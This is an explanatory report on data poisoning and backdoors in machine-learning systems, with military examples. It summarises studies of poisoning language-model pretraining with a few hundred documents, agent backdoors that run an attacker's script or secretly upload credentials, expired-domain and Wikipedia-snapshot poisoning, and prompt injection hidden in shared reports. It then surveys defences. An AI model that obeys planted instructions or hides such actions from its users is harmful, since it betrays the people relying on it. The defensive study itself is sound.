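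*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), by Chen and colleagues, explicitly requires a good attack to preserve the model's normal accuracy on clean data. It also requires that a wrong trigger never work, since a backdoor that reacts to similar patterns will eventually go off by accident. Hershkovitz is concerned with military use, where an adversary can plant a dormant backdoor long before a crisis and leave the defender unsure whether the model is clean.

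Clean-label backdoors are harder to plant because the attacker cannot change the labels. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested two such attacks with 10% of the target class poisoned. They succeeded only 48.18% and 1.78% of the time, so the experimenters raised the share to 50% to make the attacks strong enough to be worth defending against. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) reports 95.4% success on a face-recognition dataset with 30 poisoned images out of 4,921, or 0.61%.

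The difference is largely in what "clean label" means. OmClic exploits the way software shrinks images to the size a model accepts. The labeller sees one person in the full-size image, but the shrunken version the model receives shows someone else. Because the label doesn't match the image the model receives, the attack works about as well as one with false labels. A navy that checks its labels at full resolution would be checking different images from the ones it trains on.

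### The study of 250 poisoned documents

In the ship classifier, the attacker needed about nine times as many false records when there was ten times as much clean data. Earlier work on language models assumed a similar relationship and stated the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, even 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which would put the attack beyond most people. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch for their main experiment.

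The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times.

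Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to cause a denial of service, in which the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose this attack because they could measure its effect during pre-training, without first teaching the model to follow instructions.

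They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, token by token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 50 corresponds to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

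The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

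The painted mark on the ship offers a plausible explanation. In the classifier based on length, every genuine record pulls the mean back towards its true value. But clean web text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict what the model has learned about the trigger. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

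### Ablations and fine-tuning

The researchers then ran ablations, tests that vary one condition at a time to find out which ones matter. They took a published intermediate version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training from the halfway point. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, the density of poisoned examples within a batch and the frequency of poisoned batches. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive gradient steps.

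Pythia learned the switch within four wholly poisoned batches, whether the poisoning began early, midway or near the end of training. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,000 examples, so the "near-constant" number of poisoned examples needed is not 250 for every behaviour and every way of delivering the poison. When the researchers continued training on only clean data, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

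For fine-tuning they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and taught it to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples again decided the outcome. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

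According to this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, the switch to German passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean fine-tuning that followed removed most of the effect.

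### Harmful behaviour and later training

None of this shows that 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot dangerous, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and developers train a language model much further before releasing it. Souly and colleagues did not test the gibberish backdoor against realistic later training. When they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on German questions with English answers, however, the language switch almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples weakened it considerably. These tests favoured the defender, because the corrective examples directly targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted.

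Other results on whether backdoors survive later training were mixed. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Souly and colleagues, poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived later training, but one that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors tend to persist in larger models, but they inserted theirs through fine-tuning rather than pre-training.

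A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built agents that type commands into a computer and planted a backdoor that makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. All later training, which covered example answers, human preferences and rewards for completing terminal tasks, was clean.

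The backdoor survived all three stages. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in a user's own request. With this trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and in 50.9% of single attempts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. The attack succeeded more often on larger models with both triggers. On ordinary tasks, the agents almost never issued the command and performed as well as clean ones.

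Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, worked far better than imitation conversations, which reached only 3.2% with the file path. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. Prose of this kind is also harder to screen out of training data because it has no special format to search for.

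The poison at the 0.1% rate amounted to about 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. These results do not fit well with the idea that an attack needs a constant number of documents either. With the rare string and 50,000 documents, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. But these were single runs, and repeated runs at the higher poisoning rate differed widely, so the results do not establish whether the number needed grows with the training set.

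*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied a publisher who fine-tunes an agent on poisoned data and then offers it for download. When the system date reached 2026, the agent carried out the user's request but also uploaded the user's credentials, without mentioning the upload in its reply. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. In 161 further runs, the researchers varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data.

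This supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. The share still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden, since most of the backdoored models also uploaded credentials without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Chance also affected the results, as four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

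At the other extreme, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) needed very few examples to poison an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train on top of an existing model. The numbers differ so much between experiments that a single threshold would be misleading:

| Behaviour after the trigger | Where the poison entered | Poisoned examples and result | Source |
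|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's chosen output | Adapter training | 10: 1.7% success; 25: 100% | *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* |
| Switch to German | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90: over 80% success | Souly and colleagues |
| Gibberish | Pre-training | 100: failure; 250: success at all sizes | Souly and colleagues |
| Hidden upload of credentials | Fine-tuning | Below 750: failure; from about 1,000: frequent success | Pallakonda and colleagues |
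| Running the attacker's script | Pre-training, with clean training afterwards | 250: failure; about 500,000: 10.5% or 92.7%, depending on the trigger | Hu and colleagues |

The criteria for success also differ, so the table gives orders of magnitude, not a ranking. A low percentage of suspect data does not alone mean that a defender is safe. An attacker may need far more material than the figure of 250 suggests to produce a behaviour that does real harm.

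### Object detectors and military radar

Armed forces often need detectors, which find objects in a scene as well as name them. In experiments with ordinary cameras, results vary on how easily an attacker can poison one. *TransCAB* (2022) used correctly annotated images and a natural object as the trigger. Poisoning 20 of 14,041 images (0.14%) made the attack succeed more than 80% of the time on the detector YOLOv4. Images prepared for YOLOv4 also worked on its predecessor, YOLOv3, with an average success rate of 91.59%. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was a relation between objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead, and the success rate levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training data was poisoned. Detection of everything else stayed stable.

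*BadDet+* (2026) reached a much less alarming conclusion with traffic signs. Data poisoning alone could not reliably make objects disappear from a detector's output, and the attacker also had to interfere with the training procedure. Attacks that changed an object's class worked only on certain detectors, and one of them needed a poisoning rate above 50%. *BadDet+* does not refute the earlier results, because the triggers, datasets and even the definitions of the poisoning rate differ between these experiments, but it does show that an attack's success rate on one detector is a poor guide to its success rate on another.

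All three are at best a rough guide to overhead imagery, where a vehicle may cover only a few pixels and a small trigger may disappear. But a single labeller could alter 20 images in an afternoon.

*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) used MSTAR, a public collection of synthetic-aperture radar images from two US military research agencies. Each image shows a tank, armoured personnel carrier or other ground vehicle in the centre. A model trained on the original images classified 99.05% of test images correctly. The researchers then altered the background of the training images and left the vehicles untouched. One alteration reduced accuracy on clean test images to 92.68%, and another reduced it to 82.18%. These figures measure a general loss of accuracy, so they cannot be compared with backdoor success rates.

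This is probably because the models had learned to rely on the background. On test images with the same alterations, they scored 99.3% and 99.86%, higher than the clean model on clean images. So if one ally supplied both the training and test images, and an intruder had altered both, the poisoned model would look better than the clean one.

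## How false data reaches training sets and reference stores

Most of the experiments above start with false examples already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could put them there. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, found two ways to add false examples, without a break-in, to datasets that developers download from the internet.

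### Buying an expired web address

Many large image datasets contain only links to images. LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web addresses, each with a caption, because storing and republishing the pictures would be expensive and could breach copyright or privacy. To train on it, developers run a program that downloads whatever is at each address that day.

Some image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions. If the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, someone else can register it and put different pictures at the same addresses. A developer who then downloads the dataset gets the new owner's pictures with the original captions. This is called split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the list and the person who uses it see different content.

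At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset the team studied for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% across ten datasets, but its table gives minimum shares of 0.01% to 0.61% for the same ten, probably because the team updated one and not the other. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released because some of the domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

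Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset to find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They logged each request and answered it with an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers then tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. They left the captions unchanged because an attacker cannot edit them. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases. A second test tried to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture and succeeded more than 90% of the time. For these tests, the researchers had to look for domains whose images already had useful captions, and they set a budget of $1,000 to buy them. An attacker can therefore buy more than enough images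 for $60, but their captions may not suit the attack.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

A false edit to Wikipedia can reach a training set even though volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. Developers train on a downloaded snapshot of the site, which later corrections do not change. If a false edit is online for only ten minutes but the snapshot captures it, it stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call timing an edit this way frontrunning. At the time of their study, Wikipedia took snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month.

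Copying the English edition took nearly a day. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, so the previous snapshot shows roughly when a program will reach a given article:

t ≈ t₀ + (t_prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ and t₀,prev are the starting times of the new and previous snapshots, and t_prev is when the program copied the article for the previous one. If the program copied the article five hours into the previous snapshot, it will probably copy it about five hours into the new one. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes, and the team's estimate of the true time was uncertain by about as much. Roughly 32% of corrections came more than an hour after the edit, so many false edits stay in place long enough to be copied.

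For each article, the team estimated the chance that an edit would be made before the snapshot and still be there when it was taken. The average was 6.5%. The team made no edits and used only Wikipedia's own records. The estimate is cautious in some ways, since it allows only one attempt per article, but it leaves out all defences other than reverting edits. The team expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker's success rate below 6.5%.

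Of 35 non-English Wikipedia editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median share of an edition that could be poisoned was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a given page will be copied. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia for languages other than English, which matters to an ally that wants a model in its own language.

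### The official figures and the repairs

In May 2025, six agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, led by the US National Security Agency, repeated these findings in *AI Data Security*. The report's numbers match the paper's, but it omits most of the conditions attached to them.

| Figure | NSA and partner agencies | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | Can be enough for effective poisoning, for example of COYO-700M | Buys at least 0.01% of the images; no test of an attack on this budget |
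| $1,000 | Enough for effective poisoning in many instances | Tested on a private copy of one dataset |
| 6.5% | Attackers could poison "as much as" this share of Wikipedia | Estimate for the English edition, assuming no bans or editing limits |

The weaknesses had been only partly fixed when the team revised its paper. Six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, had added hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether a picture has changed, and the most popular download program could check them. COYO-700M, the agencies' example, was not among the six. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper also lacked hashes.

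For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that it could include trusted moderators' corrections. A one-day delay would let moderators catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem. In May 2025 the NSA and its partners were still recommending both measures to collectors such as Wikipedia, which suggests they did not consider the problem solved.

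### Labellers and insiders

A navy that needs labelled pictures of an opponent's frigates will not find many in a public dataset. It has to have its own pictures labelled, and the labellers can also introduce false data. Hershkovitz describes malicious workers on crowdsourcing platforms who mislabel the images that interest them and label the rest correctly. The usual precaution is to have several people label each image and accept the majority's answer.

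Suppose that 5% of a large pool of workers are colluding, and that the platform assigns three workers to each image at random. The chance that at least two of the three are colluders is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If tasks are assigned at random, colluding workers who control about 2,200 labels in a collection of 300,000 images would control only about 15 of the labels on the 2,000 images that show the ship they want to hide. If workers can choose their own tasks, two colluders can pick every image of that ship and outvote the third worker each time.

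Hershkovitz believes that 3% to 5% of annotators acting together could significantly alter a model. He compares this with research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. The comparison is not very informative, because careless workers make different mistakes, which a majority vote tends to remove, whereas colluders all make the same mistake.

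An insider at a defence contractor may be able to corrupt a training set without changing the labels. Scripts usually crop, resize and normalise the images before training, and someone who alters such a script can add false examples after reviewers have approved the originals, which remain correct. Hershkovitz also expects intelligence services to recruit people in foreign laboratories and contractors for this purpose. AI agents that collect and sort an organisation's data are a newer risk, because an intruder who takes one over gains an insider's access without recruiting anyone.

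### Deceived sensors and honest allies

An opponent who deceives a sensor leaves no trace of tampering, because the file correctly records what was in front of the sensor. Annotators may mistake a decoy for a real tank and label it falsely. They may also label a real ship correctly when its crew has changed its appearance or sound, so that the model learns the wrong features. For example, a frigate's crew might run a noisy pump whenever an allied patrol is listening. The model then learns to recognise the ship partly by the sound of the pump, and may miss the ship in wartime, when the crew switches the pump off.

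The buyer of expired domains controls perhaps one image in ten thousand, whereas an opponent controls how all of its own ships sound and so could affect every recording of them. But it would have to keep up the deception for as long as the allies are collecting, without knowing which recordings they will use, and running the pump would also make the frigate easier to find.

The NSA and its partners advise operators that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to be ordinary drift, and that abrupt changes point to an attack. Hershkovitz warns that attackers make their changes resemble natural drift. His view is more convincing for sensor data, because an opponent can change its ships' behaviour over months. He is particularly worried about satellites, because operators often cannot easily check what an object in orbit is.

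An ally can unknowingly pass on a misleading photograph or an informant's false report, and recipients may trust the report more because the ally vouches for it. The error gets worse if several allies repeat the same report and a recipient counts each copy as separate confirmation.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a frigate has moved to a certain port. Suppose also that a report of the move is four times as likely if the move is real as if it is not. One report raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Three independent reports, one from each of three allies, raise them to 64 to 9, or about 88%. If all three allies heard it from the same informant, the right figure is still 31%.

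The same problem weakens one of the agencies' recommendations for web data. The NSA and its partners suggest that a developer might trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes the attack harder, but honest websites also copy from each other. Hershkovitz notes that blogs and other wikis mirror text from Wikipedia, so a single false edit can look well supported.

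### Planted documents in reference stores

Retraining a language model for every new intelligence report would be impractical. Many organisations instead give the model a reference store, a collection of documents that it searches when answering a question. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

In a common design, the software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and compares the two:

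similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's list and d is the passage's. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they have little in common. The software puts the few highest-scoring passages in the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model writes its answer from them.

Suppose an analyst asks which port a frigate is using, and the software retrieves the three best matches from a store of 100,000 passages. The top three genuine passages score 0.78, 0.74 and 0.71. An attacker plants a passage that names the wrong port and is worded much like the question, so it scores 0.85 and displaces the third genuine passage. If the attacker planted three such passages, the model would receive only those. Doubling the size of the store with documents about other subjects would not help, because they would not score high enough to be retrieved.

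Planting false passages in a reference store does not change the model's parameters, so testing the model without the store would not reveal them. Removing the passages corrects the answer, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining. But Hershkovitz notes that this advantage disappears if the organisation later fine-tunes the model on documents from the store, because the false information then enters the model's parameters.

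For the attack to work, the software has to retrieve the planted passage and the model has to believe it:

P(wrong answer) = P(retrieved) × P(model follows it, once retrieved)

If, hypothetically, the software retrieves the passage for 90% of the relevant questions and the model follows it in 60% of those cases, the attack succeeds 54% of the time. Published success rates can measure either step or both. One measure that Hershkovitz describes counts how often the system retrieves only poisoned documents, but doesn't cover what the model then writes. He also mentions success rates above 90% for targeted and backdoor attacks, but those rates are for poisoned models and do not apply to reference stores.

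### Reports that contain instructions

A planted document can also contain an instruction, which the model may follow because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes this as indirect prompt injection, in which the model mistakes part of the data for an instruction. The attack is indirect because the text reaches the model through someone else's search or upload rather than directly from the attacker.

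Suppose an ally shares a 40-page shipping report that contains an instruction for AI assistants to leave a certain vessel out of their summaries. The instruction might be in tiny print or in a part of the file that people don't normally open. An officer who asks for a summary gets one that reads well but omits the vessel. The ally may have copied the passage from a website without noticing the instruction.

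A false statement mainly affects answers about its own subject, but an instruction can affect how the model treats everything else in the prompt. The damage an instruction does depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. An assistant that only writes summaries can mislead its reader, but one that can also send messages could pass other documents to an outsider. This is especially concerning if the assistant reads material at several levels of secrecy, because an instruction in an unclassified report could influence what it does with classified ones.

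### Evidence of real attacks

To check whether anyone had already used split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one case in the smaller dataset, a domain reseller who answered every request with an advertisement, and none in LAION-400M. This kind of search could miss a careful attacker, but it covered the method that the team had shown to be cheap.

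Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases of poisoning, but two of them, the warfarin study and the work of Carlini and colleagues, are research. He writes that timed edits to Wikipedia measurably contaminated major training corpora, but Carlini's team made no edits and only estimated what an attacker could do.

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and users bombarded it with racist and inflammatory messages. Within 16 hours and about 96,000 tweets, Tay was denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down. The company said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, but it never described the vulnerability, so outsiders cannot tell how much the messages had changed the model and how much Tay was just repeating what people had written to it.

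The Pravda network is a more serious case because a state may be behind it. According to Hershkovitz, who draws on French government and Atlantic Council investigations, this Russian-linked operation runs more than 180 fake news sites. Investigators found over 1,900 links to them in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in the Russian edition and 580 in the Ukrainian one. The content of some articles also changed, for example to describe the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an "internal conflict".

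This is good evidence that the network has placed false material where developers collect data. It is much weaker evidence for Hershkovitz's claim that the operation has poisoned the training data of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. He supports that claim by noting that none of them gave a warning when asked about the network's content. But a chatbot that searches the web may have found a Pravda page, perhaps because few other sites cover the subject. Or it may have answered as if a false claim in the question were true. Asking the same questions with web search switched off, and comparing models trained before and after the campaign, would help distinguish these explanations.

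Some people poison data openly. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them without permission learn the wrong things. The web therefore contains poisoned data, whether or not it has affected any commercial model.

The strongest official claim that attackers already tamper with training data comes from the supply-chain guidance that NCSC New Zealand co-signed. In the version updated in March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre says a joint publication on AI data security "confirmed" this tampering. It adds that other research from 2025 found several organisations had been victims, but it names neither source.

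The joint publication is most likely the NSA guidance of May 2025, whose title fits that description and which the Australian agency helped to write. In a general description of the threat, the guidance says that malicious actors "employ data poisoning to corrupt the learning process". It identifies no victim or attacker, and its detailed examples come from Carlini and colleagues. The agencies may know of classified cases, but "confirmed" is too strong for what they have published.

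The other research may be a survey of 3,001 security managers in the United States and Britain by the polling company Censuswide. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that 26% worked for organisations that had been victims of data poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* gives the same figure from the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation. ISMS.online, which commissioned the poll, sells a compliance platform. The answers are also self-reported, and poisoning is hard even for specialists to detect. Some respondents may have counted failed attempts or data that was bad but not poisoned.

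None of these public cases involves a military system. Hershkovitz's chapter on armed forces describes what poisoning could do to target recognition, logistics and maintenance, but names no incident. Armed forces that discovered poisoned data would have good reason to keep it secret.

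## Detecting poisoned data and models with hidden triggers

A navy that suspects false examples in shared images can search the images before training, limit the effect of any one example during training, or examine the finished model. If it received only the model, it can do only the last of these. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 with this case in mind. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data.

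### Filtering examples before training

The NSA and its partners recommend using anomaly detection before training to remove records that deviate statistically from the rest. This would work well against the crude attack on the ship classifier. If the lengths of genuine short ships have a mean of 100 m and a standard deviation of 10 m, a false record of 300 m is 20 standard deviations from the mean. An attacker who knew that the filter removed everything above 130 m could submit false records of exactly 130 m, but would need 51 of them instead of six to reclassify the 155 m ship.

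Pictures are harder to filter. A tanker photograph that an attacker has altered for feature collision still looks like a tanker and has normal pixel values. A strict filter also discards genuine but rare images, such as the first photographs of a new class of frigate. Poisoned text is also hard to filter. Reese and colleagues cite a study of language models in which poisoning 0.5% of the data on human preferences led to harmful behaviour that simple anomaly detection did not prevent.

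The NSA and its partners recommend deduplication mainly because repeated records skew a model, but it also stops an attacker from filling a dataset with hundreds of copies of the same document. Hashes find exact copies, and fuzzy matching finds copies with small differences. Neither would have caught many of the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues, which had little in common except the trigger.

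### Tests on a model's internal activations

A model trained on poisoned data can help to find the poison. To react to a painted mark, the network has to represent marked ships differently from unmarked ones, even if the mark is hard to spot among the pixels. Tran, Li and Madry used this in 2018 in a method called spectral signatures:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take every example with one label, such as "tanker", and record its internal representation rᵢ, the list of numbers in the last layer before the answer.
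3. Compute the mean r̄ of these lists and subtract it from each.
4. Find the direction v, a list of length 1, along which the results vary most.
5. Give each example the score sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, usually one and a half times as many as the defender thinks could be poisoned.
7. Repeat this for the other labels and train a new model on what is left.

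Suppose 100 images are labelled "tanker", but only 95 show tankers and the other five show destroyers with the painted mark. The representations have a variance of 1 in every direction within each group, but the five destroyers lie 10 units away from the tankers. This gap adds 0.95 × 0.05 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance along the line between the two groups, so step 4 finds that direction easily. The destroyers then score about 90, while a tanker two units out on the side away from the destroyers scores about 6. Removing the eight highest-scoring images discards all five destroyers and three tankers.

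If the same five destroyers are among 10,000 images, they add only 0.05 to the variance. Real representations vary more in some directions than in others even without the mark, and the method may well pick a direction unrelated to it. Adding clean data can therefore hide a backdoor from this test without making the backdoor less effective.

Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM also published in 2018, splits the representations for each label into two groups. The groups tend to be similar in size when the label is clean and unequal when it is poisoned. But a clean label that covers many daylight photographs and a few infrared ones might also split unequally, so a person has to look at the smaller group. Companies that train at Avengers Labs could not do that, because they cannot view the images.

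These tests come before the final training run, but they require a complete earlier run. That is affordable for a ship classifier but very expensive for a large language model.

### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

The NSA and its partners also advise developers to add clean data when there are only a few poisoned samples, to "outnumber" them so that the model "forgets" them. The advice holds for the classifier based on length, where more genuine records weakened the attack.

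The guidance's advice does not hold for backdoors, because clean examples lack the trigger and so barely affect them. Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents, published five months after the guidance, supports this. The advice is conditional on poisoned examples being few, but 250 documents out of many millions clearly meet that condition.

Data augmentation, one of the suggested ways to get more data, could make the problem worse. It creates slightly altered copies of existing examples, so a developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned will copy those too. Making ten variants of every example would turn 250 poisoned documents into 2,500. Asking more allies for data also brings in more feeds that someone may have compromised.

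Clean data helps if it contradicts the planted behaviour, like the German questions with English answers that nearly removed the language switch from Pythia. But the defender needs some idea of the behaviour to write such examples.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

The NSA and its partners recommend ensembles, groups of models that vote on each answer, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. This protection depends on the models having different training data, since fifty models trained on the same 300,000 images would all be exposed to any poison in those images.

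Levine and Feizi (2021) developed a version with a mathematical guarantee, called Deep Partition Aggregation. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of, say, 50 parts based only on the example's content. The developer trains one model on each part, with fixed random settings so that the same data always produces the same model. A false example therefore lands in only one part, and the other 49 models are exactly as they would have been without it.

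Suppose the 50 models look at a photograph and 35 vote "destroyer" and 15 vote "tanker". One added example can change one vote at most. After k added examples, the worst possible result is 35 − k against 15 + k, so "destroyer" still wins if

35 − k > 15 + k, which means k < 10

An attacker therefore cannot change the answer by adding nine examples, whatever they contain, but adding ten could produce a tie. Removing an example also counts as one change, while altering one may count as two because the altered version can be assigned to a different part.

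With 250 poisoned examples, the attacker could put five in every part, and the guarantee would no longer apply. To guarantee an answer against 250, the developer would need at least 501 models that all agree, each trained on about 600 of the 300,000 images. If the votes split 70 to 30, as in the example, the developer would need more than 1,250 models, each trained on fewer than 240 images. Models trained on so few images would probably perform poorly.

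The attack may still fail without a guarantee against it. If a backdoor takes roughly 250 examples whatever the size of the dataset, five per part are far too few, and an attacker would need thousands to backdoor enough models. This extrapolates from Souly and colleagues' results, which did not involve partitioned data. Partitioning would also be of little use to developers of large language models, who cannot practically divide their text among 50 models.

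Allies could instead divide the data by country and train one model per navy. A compromised navy would then control only one vote out of three, even if all 100,000 of its images were false, whereas it contributes to every part when the data is split randomly into 50. It could not change an answer on which the other two models agree. The probability that two or more navies are compromised is only 0.7% if each independently has a 5% chance, as in the earlier illustration, but it rises to 5% if the whole risk comes from a labelling vendor that all three use.

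This arrangement gives up much of what the navies wanted from pooling their images, because each model is trained on images from only one navy's waters and cameras. It also doesn't protect against an opponent who uses the same paint to fool all three models. And if one uncompromised model is wrong about a photograph, the compromised navy's model has the deciding vote. The navies could keep the pooled model for daily use and have a person check any image on which it disagrees with the three national models.

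### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger reconstruction starts from the finished model. Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It relies on the fact that a small patch is enough to make a backdoored model label any other ship a "tanker", while a clean model normally requires a large change to the picture.

For each label t, the defender searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, that make the following as small as possible:

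Σ ℓ( f( (1 − m) · x + m · p ), t ) + λ · |m|

The sum runs over some clean pictures x and is small when the model labels all of them t. The second term is the size of the mask, weighted by λ. The defender needs some clean pictures and the model's parameters to compute gradients, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's chosen label.

Suppose a model distinguishes ten classes of ship. The smallest masks for nine of them cover between 84 and 116 pixels, but the mask for the tenth covers only 9. The median is 99 pixels, and the typical distance from it, estimated as 1.48 times the median absolute deviation, is about 11 pixels. The tenth mask is about eight times that distance from the median, and Neural Cleanse flags anything beyond twice that distance. The defender also has a picture of the probable trigger and can test it.

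Reese and colleagues note that this kind of search assumes a small and consistent trigger, takes a lot of computation and can struggle if several triggers lead to the same label. The search can also find triggers that nobody planted. A clean model may have learned to recognise cows by the grass around them, so that a patch of grass works like a backdoor. The TrojAI researchers call these natural trojans. In one clean model, the error rate for the class "military facility" differed significantly between images taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and all others. Finding such a weakness is useful because an adversary could exploit it, but the supplier of the model may be innocent.

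### Scanning the weights

Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for traces of a backdoor without running the model on any input. A team at the University of California, San Diego examined the last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger has to make the model classify every kind of ship as a tanker, the tanker row must respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, and it tends to accumulate large positive weights. The team added up the weights in each row and tested whether one total was an outlier.

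If the totals for five classes are 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 5.1, the test divides the gap between the two largest totals by the whole range, (5.1 − 2.6) / (5.1 − 2.1) ≈ 0.83. The fifth class is suspect because this is above 0.71, the usual threshold for five numbers.

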